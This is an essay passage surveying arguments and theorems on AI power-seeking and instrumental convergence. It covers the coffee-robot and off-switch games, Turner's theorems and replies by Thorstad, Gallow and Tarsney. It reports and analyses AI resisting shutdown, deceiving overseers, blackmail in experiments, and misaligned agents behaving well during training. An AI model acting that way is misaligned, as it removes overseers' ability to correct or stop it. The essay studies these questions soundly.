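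But some preferences do affect more than the choice itself. In the same experiments, the models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, which they had probably been trained to avoid. Marks and colleagues describe a prompt in which a user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless probability puzzle and a plan to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5, continuing the *user's* sentence, had the coin land on the puzzle 88% of the time and on the poison 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same model was typically close to even across many versions of the test. Training can therefore instil a preference that shows up outside the Assistant's own lines, although in both cases the preference is for avoiding harm.

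There is less evidence about whether such behavior persists over long tasks, because most of these experiments score single answers or short pieces of work. Marks and colleagues cite research in which emotional conversations made models drift from the Assistant character. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can repeatedly make a model misaligned and then aligned again. In an earlier version of that experiment, a few good examples seemed to realign the model almost at once, but the effect came largely from differences in the length of the answers. These results don't suggest a fixed ambition, but neither study followed a model through weeks of work with access to money and tools.

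Researchers can look inside a model for patterns of activity that go with a trait. Marks and colleagues describe work by Wang and others, who found such a pattern in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters, and strengthening or weakening it makes the misbehaviour more or less common. This is good evidence that fine-tuning brought out a character the model already knew. Anthropic has also compared the internal patterns for many characters in three models. The patterns differed mainly by how much the character resembled an assistant, with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other.

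These measurements don't settle whether the underlying network has goals beyond those of the character it plays. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while that suits it. At the other, it is more like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. They are unsure which is closer to the truth, and think that much heavier post-training could create goals that belong to no character. *An Emergent Mirage* expresses more doubt, having found only limited evidence of a stable internal mark of misalignment.

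The present evidence fits a model playing a part better than one with a lasting appetite for power, because the behaviour changes so much with the wording and setting. But the difference is one of degree. If training made a model play the same part in nearly every setting, whatever the user typed, we would have little reason not to call it a motive.

### Why playing the part can be enough

A language model working as an agent can do real harm while playing a role, because computers carry out the commands it writes. If a model managing a hospital's records imitates a vengeful machine from fiction and deletes them, the records are lost whether or not the model wanted revenge. Role-play may also explain why models in some experiments resorted to blackmail or resisted shutdown, but that explanation would not protect the person being blackmailed.

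A takeover is harder this way than a single act of harm, because it would probably require many steps over a long time, and a character that vanishes when the subject changes would be poorly suited to that. But some characters are patient. Marks and colleagues mention *The Manchurian Candidate*, whose sleeper agent doesn't know what he is, and worry that a model might continue a similar story, in which the Assistant is sincerely helpful until the plot turns.

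## How an ordinary goal can make power useful

A machine with no evolved drive for power and no villainous character might still seek power if it helped the machine do its job. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that this would be true of a great many jobs, including harmless ones.

### Why different goals share the same means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that unless its designers are very careful, a robot built only to play chess will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for people's safety.

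Omohundro assumes very little about the robot. In the transcript of a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defines an intelligent system as one that tries to reach a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. It doesn't matter what the goal is or how engineers built the system. An unplugged chess robot plays no chess, so by its own standard any action that lets someone unplug it is a very poor one. The robot also has a reason to protect its goal. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, points out that a robot reprogrammed to play checkers as well would play less chess. The robot would judge that change by its current goal, not by its new one. Finally, space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and a robot that values only chess has no reason to care whom it takes them from.

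Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return because failing to do so would get them into trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do their taxes. In his view, a machine could seek control for an equally mundane reason.

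Bostrom's version of the claim, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that certain instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He limits the argument for self-preservation to goals that extend some way into the future. He also thinks software may have more reason to protect its goals than to protect itself. Losing one copy matters little if an identical copy can finish the work, but changing every copy's goal would end the project.

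Bostrom adds several qualifications. An agent might change its own goals to become a more trustworthy partner in a deal. It might not gather resources if the drawbacks outweigh the benefits or if rivals already hold them. And even if we know which instrumental goals an agent has, we may not be able to predict how it will pursue them.

Researchers disagree about how wide the "wide range" of goals is. Alex Turner and colleagues later turned part of the claim into theorems, and the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised what people infer from them. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow used decision theory to study agents with randomly chosen desires. He found some bias towards keeping their desires and their options, but none towards survival. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) replies that this matters less for a goal that needs the system to keep running. Such a system will achieve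 less if someone shuts it down early. Most long jobs that people would want to give a machine are of this kind.

### The coffee robot

In 2019 LeCun shared on Facebook the article he and Zador had written, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. Ben Pace later collected the exchange as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

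Stuart Russell gave a toy example using a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of how an agent's actions lead to results and rewards. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person may switch it off before it succeeds, but the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell wrote that the robot "will necessarily press that button" however small the risk of shutdown, even though it has no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct.

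To see what this depends on, suppose that the coffee is worth 1 and that there is a 0.01 chance that the person switches the robot off first. The robot's two options are then worth:

leave the person alone: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

disable the person: 1 − cost

The robot attacks only if it would lose less than 0.01 in total by doing so, including any penalty its designers have set for harming people. Russell is right that, like the controller of the bottle factory, the robot can have a reason to attack without any appetite for power. But "necessarily" is true only because the robot in his example loses nothing by pressing the button. If it would lose 0.02, it does better to leave the person alone and accept a small risk of failure.

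Zador made much the same objection. He asked who had decided that switching off the human was the best solution, and pointed out that people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. If a failed attack means no coffee, the attack has to succeed more than 99% of the time to be worthwhile, even if it has no other drawback. Attacking is even harder to justify when the robot has a gentler option. Suppose asking the person to wait a minute lowers the outcome's value by 0.001 but cuts the risk of shutdown to 0.002. Asking is then worth 0.997, so attacking is better only if it loses less than 0.003.

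Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot wouldn't need to kill anyone, because it could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. Russell answered that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Zador's objection is therefore a better argument against the claim that robots would kill people than against the claim that people would lose control of them.

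LeCun added that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than built-in ones, citing the orangutan's lack of interest in domination as evidence. That may be true of animals, but a system that maximises expected utility weights an instrumental goal solely by its contribution to the final goal. If the final goal is impossible without the instrumental one, the instrumental goal can carry nearly as much weight as the final goal itself.

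### Whether designers can write the safeguards

LeCun's main reply was that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very intelligent and powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He compared it to building cars without brakes. In the coffee example, a safeguard is a penalty for injuring people. If the robot loses 1 point for injuring a person and gains 1 for fetching the coffee, injuring someone to get the coffee can never raise its total score.

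That deals with the toy example, but it only rules out the act the designers thought of. The robot could lock the kitchen door instead, which injures nobody. If they add a penalty for locking doors, it could break down a neighbour's fence to get to the shop and mislead the person by saying that the coffee is already on its way. Richard Mallah, who also took part in the debate, said there were too many caveats to add each one to an objective, and that commercial pressure would encourage companies to use AI before they had made it safe enough. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi was more optimistic but agreed that giving machines the right values was still a research challenge.

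LeCun then said that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a measure. Russell replied that Facebook had changed these objectives because they were wrong, after putting them into a system that reached billions of people. Facebook's designers were clever, so the example counted against LeCun's view that only stupid designers would make this kind of mistake.

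LeCun found the episode unremarkable. He argued that nobody can predict every effect of an objective, so designers need a way to correct it when problems appear, as Facebook did. This is better than expecting the first attempt to be right, and engineers correct most technology this way. But it works only if the machine accepts the correction. Facebook's software could not stop its engineers, whereas Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to prevent anyone from adding checkers.

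Designers might instead make human welfare the machine's goal, to avoid having to list every harm. Clark argues that this would protect people's lives better than their control over the machine. Suppose a system tries to maximise the total welfare of a million people, ten of whom can switch it off. If it deceived those ten so thoroughly that their lives became worthless, the total would fall by only 0.001%, provided that everyone counts equally and nobody else suffers. If escaping their interference raised the total by more than that, deceiving them would increase total welfare. Clark openly assumes that the system sees no value in the overseers' corrections, and the conclusion depends on this.

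The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio tried to summarise the debate by suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk with all of humanity at stake. Bengio thought it reasonable to expect a solution but was not sure people would find one. He also worried that a single careless or greedy person might release a dangerous system even if others knew how to build a safe one. LeCun claimed that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such", but what he showed about safeguards supports only a much weaker claim.

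### Goals that end when people say so

Boudry wants to remove the incentive. In his essay for Human Progress, he says that an AI system's goals should always be conditional and limited in time, so that it pursues a task only while it is running and subject to further instructions. His example is a chess program, which chooses moves that help it win but won't resist if someone switches it off just before checkmate. Its "goal" concerns one game, or even one move, and doesn't carry over to other situations as a person's goals do.

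Such a program models only the board. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues against Omohundro that more computing power would let the program examine more moves but wouldn't lead it to consider its electricity supply. This objection is weaker if Omohundro's robot can plan in the physical world, where someone unplugging it could affect whether it wins.

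LeCun said in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous in this sense. Companies now use language models as agents that read messages, run programs and choose their next steps, so these systems can consider actions that affect the people supervising them. Boudry says language models are completely indifferent to shutdown. Some have interfered with it in experiments, but they may have been acting out a role, as he argues.

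A time limit helps most when the task is short. LeCun made the same point about the coffee robot, which has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee. But Bostrom had argued years earlier that a system told to make exactly 32 paperclips could go on gathering resources afterwards to keep checking the count. It would do so only if its goal included no relevant penalty for checking, so a small penalty for using time or electricity should be enough to stop it.

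Long tasks are harder because the incentive lasts as long as the task. Suppose a job is worth 1 when finished and nothing before then, and each day there is a 1% chance that someone permanently shuts the agent down.

| Length of the job | Chance of finishing if the agent leaves the switch alone | Highest cost worth paying to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 30 days | 0.74 | 0.26 |
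| 100 days | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 365 days | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Boudry recommends giving tasks a deadline, and a year-long job has one. But an agent that cared only about finishing the job would still give up nearly all of the job's value to be safe from interruption. The deadline therefore does little to reduce the agent's incentive to avoid interruption, and his proposal depends on the agent remaining open to further instructions.

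That condition is difficult to turn into a goal. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), people must be able to turn the system off safely, and the system must neither block the shutdown nor try to cause it, and must otherwise do its work well. If shutdown scores 0, the agent in the table has a reason to block it. If shutdown scores more than the agent expects from working, it has a reason to provoke someone into pressing the switch. Designers could make the agent indifferent by setting the score for shutdown equal to what it would otherwise have expected. But an indifferent agent has no reason to keep the switch working, and might cut the wire to save a little electricity.

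Boudry suggests adding a rule that any resistance to shutdown or reprogramming reduces the reward to zero. If the rule always detects resistance, it works, since even a 3% chance of finishing the year-long job is better than a certain reward of zero. But the rule might detect only some of the ways in which an agent could resist. In that case, if resisting has no other drawback and always succeeds, the last column of the table also gives the share of resistance that the rule must detect to deter the agent. The rule can miss almost all resistance for a one-day errand, but must detect at least 97% of it for a year-long job.

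What counts as resistance isn't always obvious. An agent might keep quiet about a problem that would make its supervisor stop the work, or hand the rest of the job to another agent before the supervisor arrives. Similarly, Omohundro said in his talk that if designers gave a system a kind of revulsion at changing its own code, it might build another agent to make the change.

Boudry also writes as though developers encode a system's goals directly, when in practice they train language models and then give them instructions. A developer can tell a model never to resist shutdown, but the instruction becomes part of the model's input, and training determines how reliably the model follows it. Boudry himself considers present agents too unpredictable to have unrestricted access to people's email and bank accounts.

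He is right that intelligence doesn't force a machine to have the kind of goal that Omohundro describes. Researchers are trying to build other kinds, including goals that would make a system *corrigible*, which means that it lets people modify it or turn it off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to convert a goal into one that accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) looks for a small set of reward functions that would guarantee corrigibility in a simple formal setting.

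### The off-switch game

The coffee robot is certain that coffee is the only thing that matters. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016) asked what would happen if a machine were unsure of its goal.

In their game, a robot tries to do what is good for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the robot off. If the robot is switched off, the result is worth 0 to both.

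Suppose the robot thinks an act has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. The person knows which it is.

act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

propose it and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting for the person's decision is better by 4, because she stops the act whenever it would harm her. The robot keeps its off switch working because her decision gives it information it lacks.

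This is the main difference from the coffee robot, for which being switched off is just bad luck. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare that kind of shutdown to a lightning strike, since the robot learns nothing from it about whether it was doing the right thing. They prove that if the person always chooses what is best for her, the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision, and does better whenever it thinks the act could turn out either good or bad.

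The advantage disappears as the robot becomes certain. It also shrinks if the person makes mistakes. Let *p* be the robot's confidence that the act is good, and suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the act is good or bad. When *p* is at least 0.5:

advantage of waiting = 10 × (1 − *p* − *e*)

The robot should therefore wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

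| Robot's confidence that the act is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

If a person errs 10% of the time, a robot that is 90% confident it is right gains nothing by waiting for her decision, and a more confident robot does better to ignore her. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But the calculation uses the robot's own estimate of its reliability, so a robot that is 99% confident and mistaken will overrule an adult who could have corrected it.

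*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different version of the game. If the person reasons imperfectly, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no information about what people want would have no basis for choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

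The game also has no penalty for waiting. If each question carried a penalty of 1, perhaps because the person takes hours to answer, a robot that is 95% confident would act without asking, because consulting even someone who never makes mistakes would raise its expected payoff by only 0.5 before the penalty. An agent on a long job might face that choice hundreds of times.

Nor will the person always know more than the machine. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that helps someone to delete files. Only the person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and they have these values:

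| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she can judge only by which version of the system she has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she agrees. The average over the four cases is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking, which loses at most 1, and asks only about new code, which might crash her computer.

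So the assistant sometimes acts without her approval, even though it wants what she wants and she decides perfectly well with what she knows. If it could tell her everything it had seen, she could safely make every decision, but Garber and colleagues found that allowing only limited communication can make the assistant defer less. This is awkward for people who oversee very capable systems, which may know a great deal that they can't easily explain.

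All these results assume a machine that already tries to do what is good for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* points out that nobody yet knows how to build one reliably, so the off-switch game can't replace the safeguards that LeCun took for granted. A robot that values only coffee learns nothing useful when someone reaches for the switch, no matter how uncertain it is about what that person wants.

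## What the mathematical results on power-seeking prove

Omohundro and Bostrom argued in words that a few means, such as staying switched on, would help with most goals. Proving a claim about "most" goals requires saying what the possible goals are and how to count them, and *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) does both.

### A simple count

Suppose an agent can choose any of ten states and will stay in the one it chooses. In one state it is switched off, and the other nine are rooms in a building. Its goal gives each state a reward, a number that measures how good the state is for that goal. We don't know the goal, so we assign the rewards at random by writing ten different numbers on cards, shuffling them and dealing one to each state. On average, the highest number lands on shutdown in one deal out of ten, so an agent that picks the state with the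 highest reward stays switched on in the other nine.

The agent usually avoids shutdown because shutdown is best only one time in ten, and it usually avoids any particular room for the same reason. The count doesn't depend on the agent fearing death or wanting control. The numbers on the cards don't matter as long as they differ, but the number of rooms does. With 999 rooms, shutdown would be best one time in a thousand.

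### The model and its two theorems

Turner and colleagues prove results of this type for a large class of environments. They use a Markov decision process, as Russell did for his coffee robot. It has four parts:

- *States* are the situations the agent can be in. There are finitely many.
- *Actions* move the agent from one state to another, sometimes with an element of chance.
- A *reward function*, R, gives every state *s* a number R(*s*) and stands for the agent's goal.
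- The *discount rate*, γ, sets how much later rewards count. The model multiplies a reward *t* steps away by γ to the power *t*. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value, and at 0.99 it keeps about 90%.

A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state. An optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards, and V\*(*s*) is that total for an agent starting in state *s*.

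On one common view among philosophers, power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues turn this into a formula by averaging over the possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Subtracting R(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't change. The fraction stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is roughly the reward per step that the agent can expect to get from then on.

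If each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, an agent that can't leave shutdown gets 1/2 on average, so its power is 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, its power is 2/3, because the higher of two such random numbers averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

The theorem about power generalises this pattern. If every future open to the agent from state B has a counterpart among the futures open from state A, once we rename some of the states, then A has at least as much power as B for most reward functions. "Most" means that if we start from any view about which rewards are likely, and shuffle which state gets which reward in every possible way, at least as many shuffles give A more power as give B more.

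The other theorem concerns what the agent should do. Suppose one door leads to two rooms, another door leads to a third, and the agent can't enter any of the rooms another way. Choosing the door with two rooms is then optimal for most reward functions. If the third room has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of one of the other two puts the best room behind the first door. Each reward function that makes the second door optimal can therefore be matched with a different one that makes the first door optimal, and some of the latter are left over. If the three rewards are all different, the first door leads to the best room in two thirds of their possible arrangements.

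Models like this usually represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so avoiding it tends to keep more options open. Turner and colleagues prove that, for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, avoiding shutdown is better under most reward functions. They illustrate this with Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player. If a ghost is immediately to the left, going left ends the game, while other directions lead to thousands of possible futures. Avoiding the ghost is therefore better under most ways of scoring the game, including ones unrelated to the real score.

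These results are not true by definition. Turner and colleagues also constructed a small environment in which one path leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The path to less power is optimal twice as often, because the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. An agent with a particular goal may therefore have no reason to take a longer route to keep other options open.

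### What the theorems leave out

The theorems cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues go further in their discussion, where they conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment." They haven't proved this, and they say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power would disempower anyone else. In the ten-state example, the agent can avoid shutdown in any of nine rooms without taking anything from anyone.

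The model also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and acts optimally, which real systems seldom do. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that the tendency to seek power doesn't depend on optimal choice. They call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if changing the rewards can redirect it from one outcome to another, and they prove that being retargetable is enough to produce the tendency. For example, a mediocre planner that heads for whatever looks most rewarding is retargetable, while a machine that presses the same button whatever the rewards is not.

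This extends the result to many more kinds of agent, but the count still covers all the ways of assigning rewards to states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't assign rewards at random, since they usually try to specify a good reward function.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

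- *Power is useful*: having it would help many agents to achieve their goals.
- *Agents pursue power*: many intelligent agents would probably try to get it.
- *Agents pursue power to the point of catastrophe*: they would probably seek so much that success would permanently disempower humanity.

When Bostrom states instrumental convergence, he infers in a single sentence that agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would be useful for many goals. Thorstad objects that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Very few people seek to rule the world, and most wouldn't want to. Gallow similarly says in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billionaire's wealth would be useful to him, but trying to get it wouldn't be worth the time, and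 he would probably fail.

Thorstad leaves the bank alone mainly because he cares about other people, but a machine that values only coffee would not. Gallow is put off by the drawbacks and risks, which could also deter the coffee machine.

One of Thorstad's three objections to using the theorems as evidence for the catastrophic claim is that they support a different premise. They give a reason to expect that a machine trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, but they don't show that a machine would try to disempower anyone in the first place. Power in the formal sense doesn't show this either, because an agent that wants to save whales has more of it whenever it is better placed to save them.

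This is right about what Turner and colleagues prove. But a machine that successfully resists shutdown has already taken some control from people, even if it wants nothing else from them. How much this matters depends on what it does next, which we can't infer from the theorems.

Thorstad also argues that the threat may be easy to remove. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state in our example with 91 linked states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. He calls such a network Dreamland. The agent can move freely among these states or stay in one, but it can never leave the network. It now has 100 places to end up. In the original example, the agent stayed switched on nine times in ten. By the same method of counting, the highest reward is now in Dreamland 91 times in 100, so the agent usually goes there.

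If we trust the count of states, we can make most agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland. We might object that a clever agent would see that 91 ways of counting sheep are much the same, and would treat them like a single shutdown state. But this objection also undermines the original argument about shutdown, which relied on the number of states.

This is a serious problem for the count, but less so for Omohundro's reasoning. The controller of our bottle factory makes no bottles in Dreamland, no matter how it counts the sheep. It would avoid all 91 states for the same reason it avoids shutdown, and we don't need a theorem about random rewards to see this. We learn little from the number of states until we know which differences between them matter to the agent.

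The remaining objection is that we can infer little about a given agent from facts about most possible rewards. Thorstad imagines that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the numbers were swapped, but it isn't by chance that he has the values he does. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, helping her is best under only a quarter of the possible arrangements of the four values, yet he is no more dangerous than before. He argues that a superintelligent system with imperfect moral training could likewise still reliably learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity.

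### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, had already tried to include training in the model. They count only the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible.

Training can leave much about an agent's goals undecided. In the video game CoinRun, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Its goal could have been either to get the coin or to reach the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

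Now suppose a trained agent is in a new situation, where it can either shut down or go on to states it has never visited. Training didn't involve the rewards of those states, so we can shuffle them without contradicting anything the agent did before. If the agent can return repeatedly to any of *n* new states and its goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of those states gives a goal that favours staying on. So at most one in *n* + 1 of the goals compatible with its training favours shutdown. With nine such states, that is again at most one in ten.

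The proof applies only to an agent that learns a definite goal and cares a lot about the distant future. It also assumes that rewards are never negative, since an agent that expected only losses would do best to stop. And the new situation must be so unfamiliar that the agent can't return from it to any state it knew in training.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training picks at random among the compatible goals, which Thorstad disputes. A person who gets his first opportunity for blackmail extends attitudes he already has, rather than acquiring a random one. Krakovna and Kramar show that good behaviour in training doesn't rule out a goal that favours staying on, but not how often training produces such a goal. They ask for further work on how likely their assumptions are to hold.

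### What random desires would favour

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, has random desires. Each way the world could turn out has a utility, a number for how much Sia wants it. These numbers are independent and have the same average, and each is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it. Sia picks the act with the highest expected utility.

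Under these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer one act as the other in a single choice between two, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is dancing. When there are three or more acts, some can be more likely than others, but Gallow proves that Sia has at least a 25% chance of choosing any given act out of three, and at least a 12.5% chance out of four.

He does find three biases. One is that, if the random numbers follow a bell curve, Sia is somewhat more likely to choose an act with a predictable result than a gamble. A gamble's expected utility is an average of several random numbers, so it is seldom the highest available.

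Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it could choose either *a* or *b* with its present desires, but would certainly choose *a* if they changed. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two random numbers, while changing them gives it only one. If all three numbers are drawn in the same way, keeping its desires is better two times in three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the wider principle, arguing that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's example doesn't seem to depend on that requirement, because Sia compares the results using the desires it has when it decides.

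The last bias is towards choices that leave more choices for later. Suppose Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and choose from tomorrow's prizes. If there are ten prizes in all, then by the same reasoning as in the ten-state count, today's is the best one time in ten, so Sia will probably wait.

But the option that leaves more choices can also be the more dangerous one. Gallow also imagines a game of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or it can play and, if it survives, face the same decision again. If it commits to a complete plan at the start, it will probably play, because most possible plans begin with playing.

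Gallow doesn't think these biases make it likely that Sia would exterminate people. People's reaction to an attack would be hard to predict, so a bias towards predictable results would count against attacking. Sia might also face fewer choices in a world without people, since other agents keep presenting it with new decisions. And even if extermination were more likely than some other acts, it might still be very unlikely. When people pick a number between one and a billion, they choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

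### When more power is worth a risk

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) agrees with Gallow and Thorstad that nobody had yet proved the claim about power in a general form, but he thinks there is some truth in it. He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in final outcomes. He defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes.

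Suppose one position gives an agent every option that another does, plus more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the position with more options. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a living agent can still do nothing, which is all a dead one can do. If the extra options extend the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, nearly any agent will choose the position that offers them.

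Such an agent will also accept some risk to gain more power. Suppose, with invented figures, that its expected utility is 0.5 if it stays where it is, 0.7 if it tries to gain more power and succeeds, and 0.2 if it tries and fails. It should try whenever the chance of failure is below 40%.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes. In one position, it can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 25%, leaving the others at about 8% each. The table shows the agent's chance of getting an outcome it is content with.

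| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Content with every outcome but one | 100% | 92% |
| Content with only one outcome | 11% | 25% |

We can't say which position an agent would prefer without knowing whether it is easy or hard to please.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem. No agent that maximises expected utility would rank any other position above it, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most informative about a machine with a good chance of controlling almost everything. It may be relatively uninformative in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out a quiet life. Even near-absolute power might not tempt an agent that already expects to do very well, or one with a strong aversion to seeking power.

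### Whether the argument needs random goals

The best replies to Thorstad don't depend on counting all possible goals. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from a system that plans well and already has faulty objectives. Such a system has an incentive to seek power because power would help it achieve those objectives, regardless of how many possible agents wouldn't seek it. Carlsmith allows that training systems not to seek power may be fairly easy, since developers can try to do this, which evolution never did.

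Richard Ngo and colleagues argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) that training could strengthen dangerous goals. A misaligned agent that expects its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour will behave well during training and earn high rewards, which then reinforce the misaligned goals behind its good behaviour. If this is right, training does not produce a random sample of goals, and the goals it produces may lean towards seeking power. But the argument applies only to an agent that already has dangerous goals and understands that its supervisors are judging it.

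Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong. In one of his examples, an agent was supposed to keep the number of visibly dry tomatoes low, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. But he points out that misalignment can be trivial, as in a system that gives slightly too much weight to whether people drink green tea. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to people's loss of control, or far too much to something else.

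He expects such gross errors to become less likely as systems grow more capable and learn from a wider range of situations. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and said its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering.

The answer shows that the model can recognise the harm, which a simple reward function can't. But it is only weak evidence of what the model would do if it had a laboratory. Tarsney adds that the exact odds may not matter much, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. Neither side can derive such a probability from the theorems alone, because it depends on how training affects an agent's goals.

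### What follows for violence

Violence does not appear in any of the theorems. The agents in them move from state to state, and hiding from a guard, bribing him and killing him are mathematically equivalent if all three lead to the same state.

If the agent in the ten-state example can reach one of the nine rooms only by killing a guard, that room is still best one time in ten, so this violent ending is as unlikely as shutdown. But if guards block eight of the nine rooms, the agent's favourite is behind a guard eight times in ten. It would then kill to get there, provided that killing carries no penalty, always works and is the only way in. If a failed attack would lead to shutdown, any chance of failure makes violence the best choice less often.

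The result therefore depends on how much people are blocking what the agent wants, and on what else would get them to stop. Tarsney points out that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and are so meek that any of them would give way if another asked for something different. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. When agents want different things and won't give way, gaining power does come at least partly at someone else's expense. But an agent can remove a person's veto by persuading, paying or deceiving them as well as by shooting them, and the theorems give no reason to expect one method over another.

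## When a machine could ignore people, and when ignoring them would harm them

Under the theorems, a machine has no reason to attack people if nobody stands in the way of its goal. This is true of most tasks. For example, a program that plans train timetables or searches for new antibiotics would gain nothing from a war. Sceptics say a machine would simply do its job, and they are right about many jobs.

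### Why a stronger machine might have less reason to attack

Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, suggests that machines could become less dangerous once they no longer need us, though people often worry about the reverse. He wants to give AI systems some legal rights, such as the right to own property, so they can pursue their goals openly. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that a machine might still gain by harming people, for instance by starting a pandemic, since machines don't get sick.

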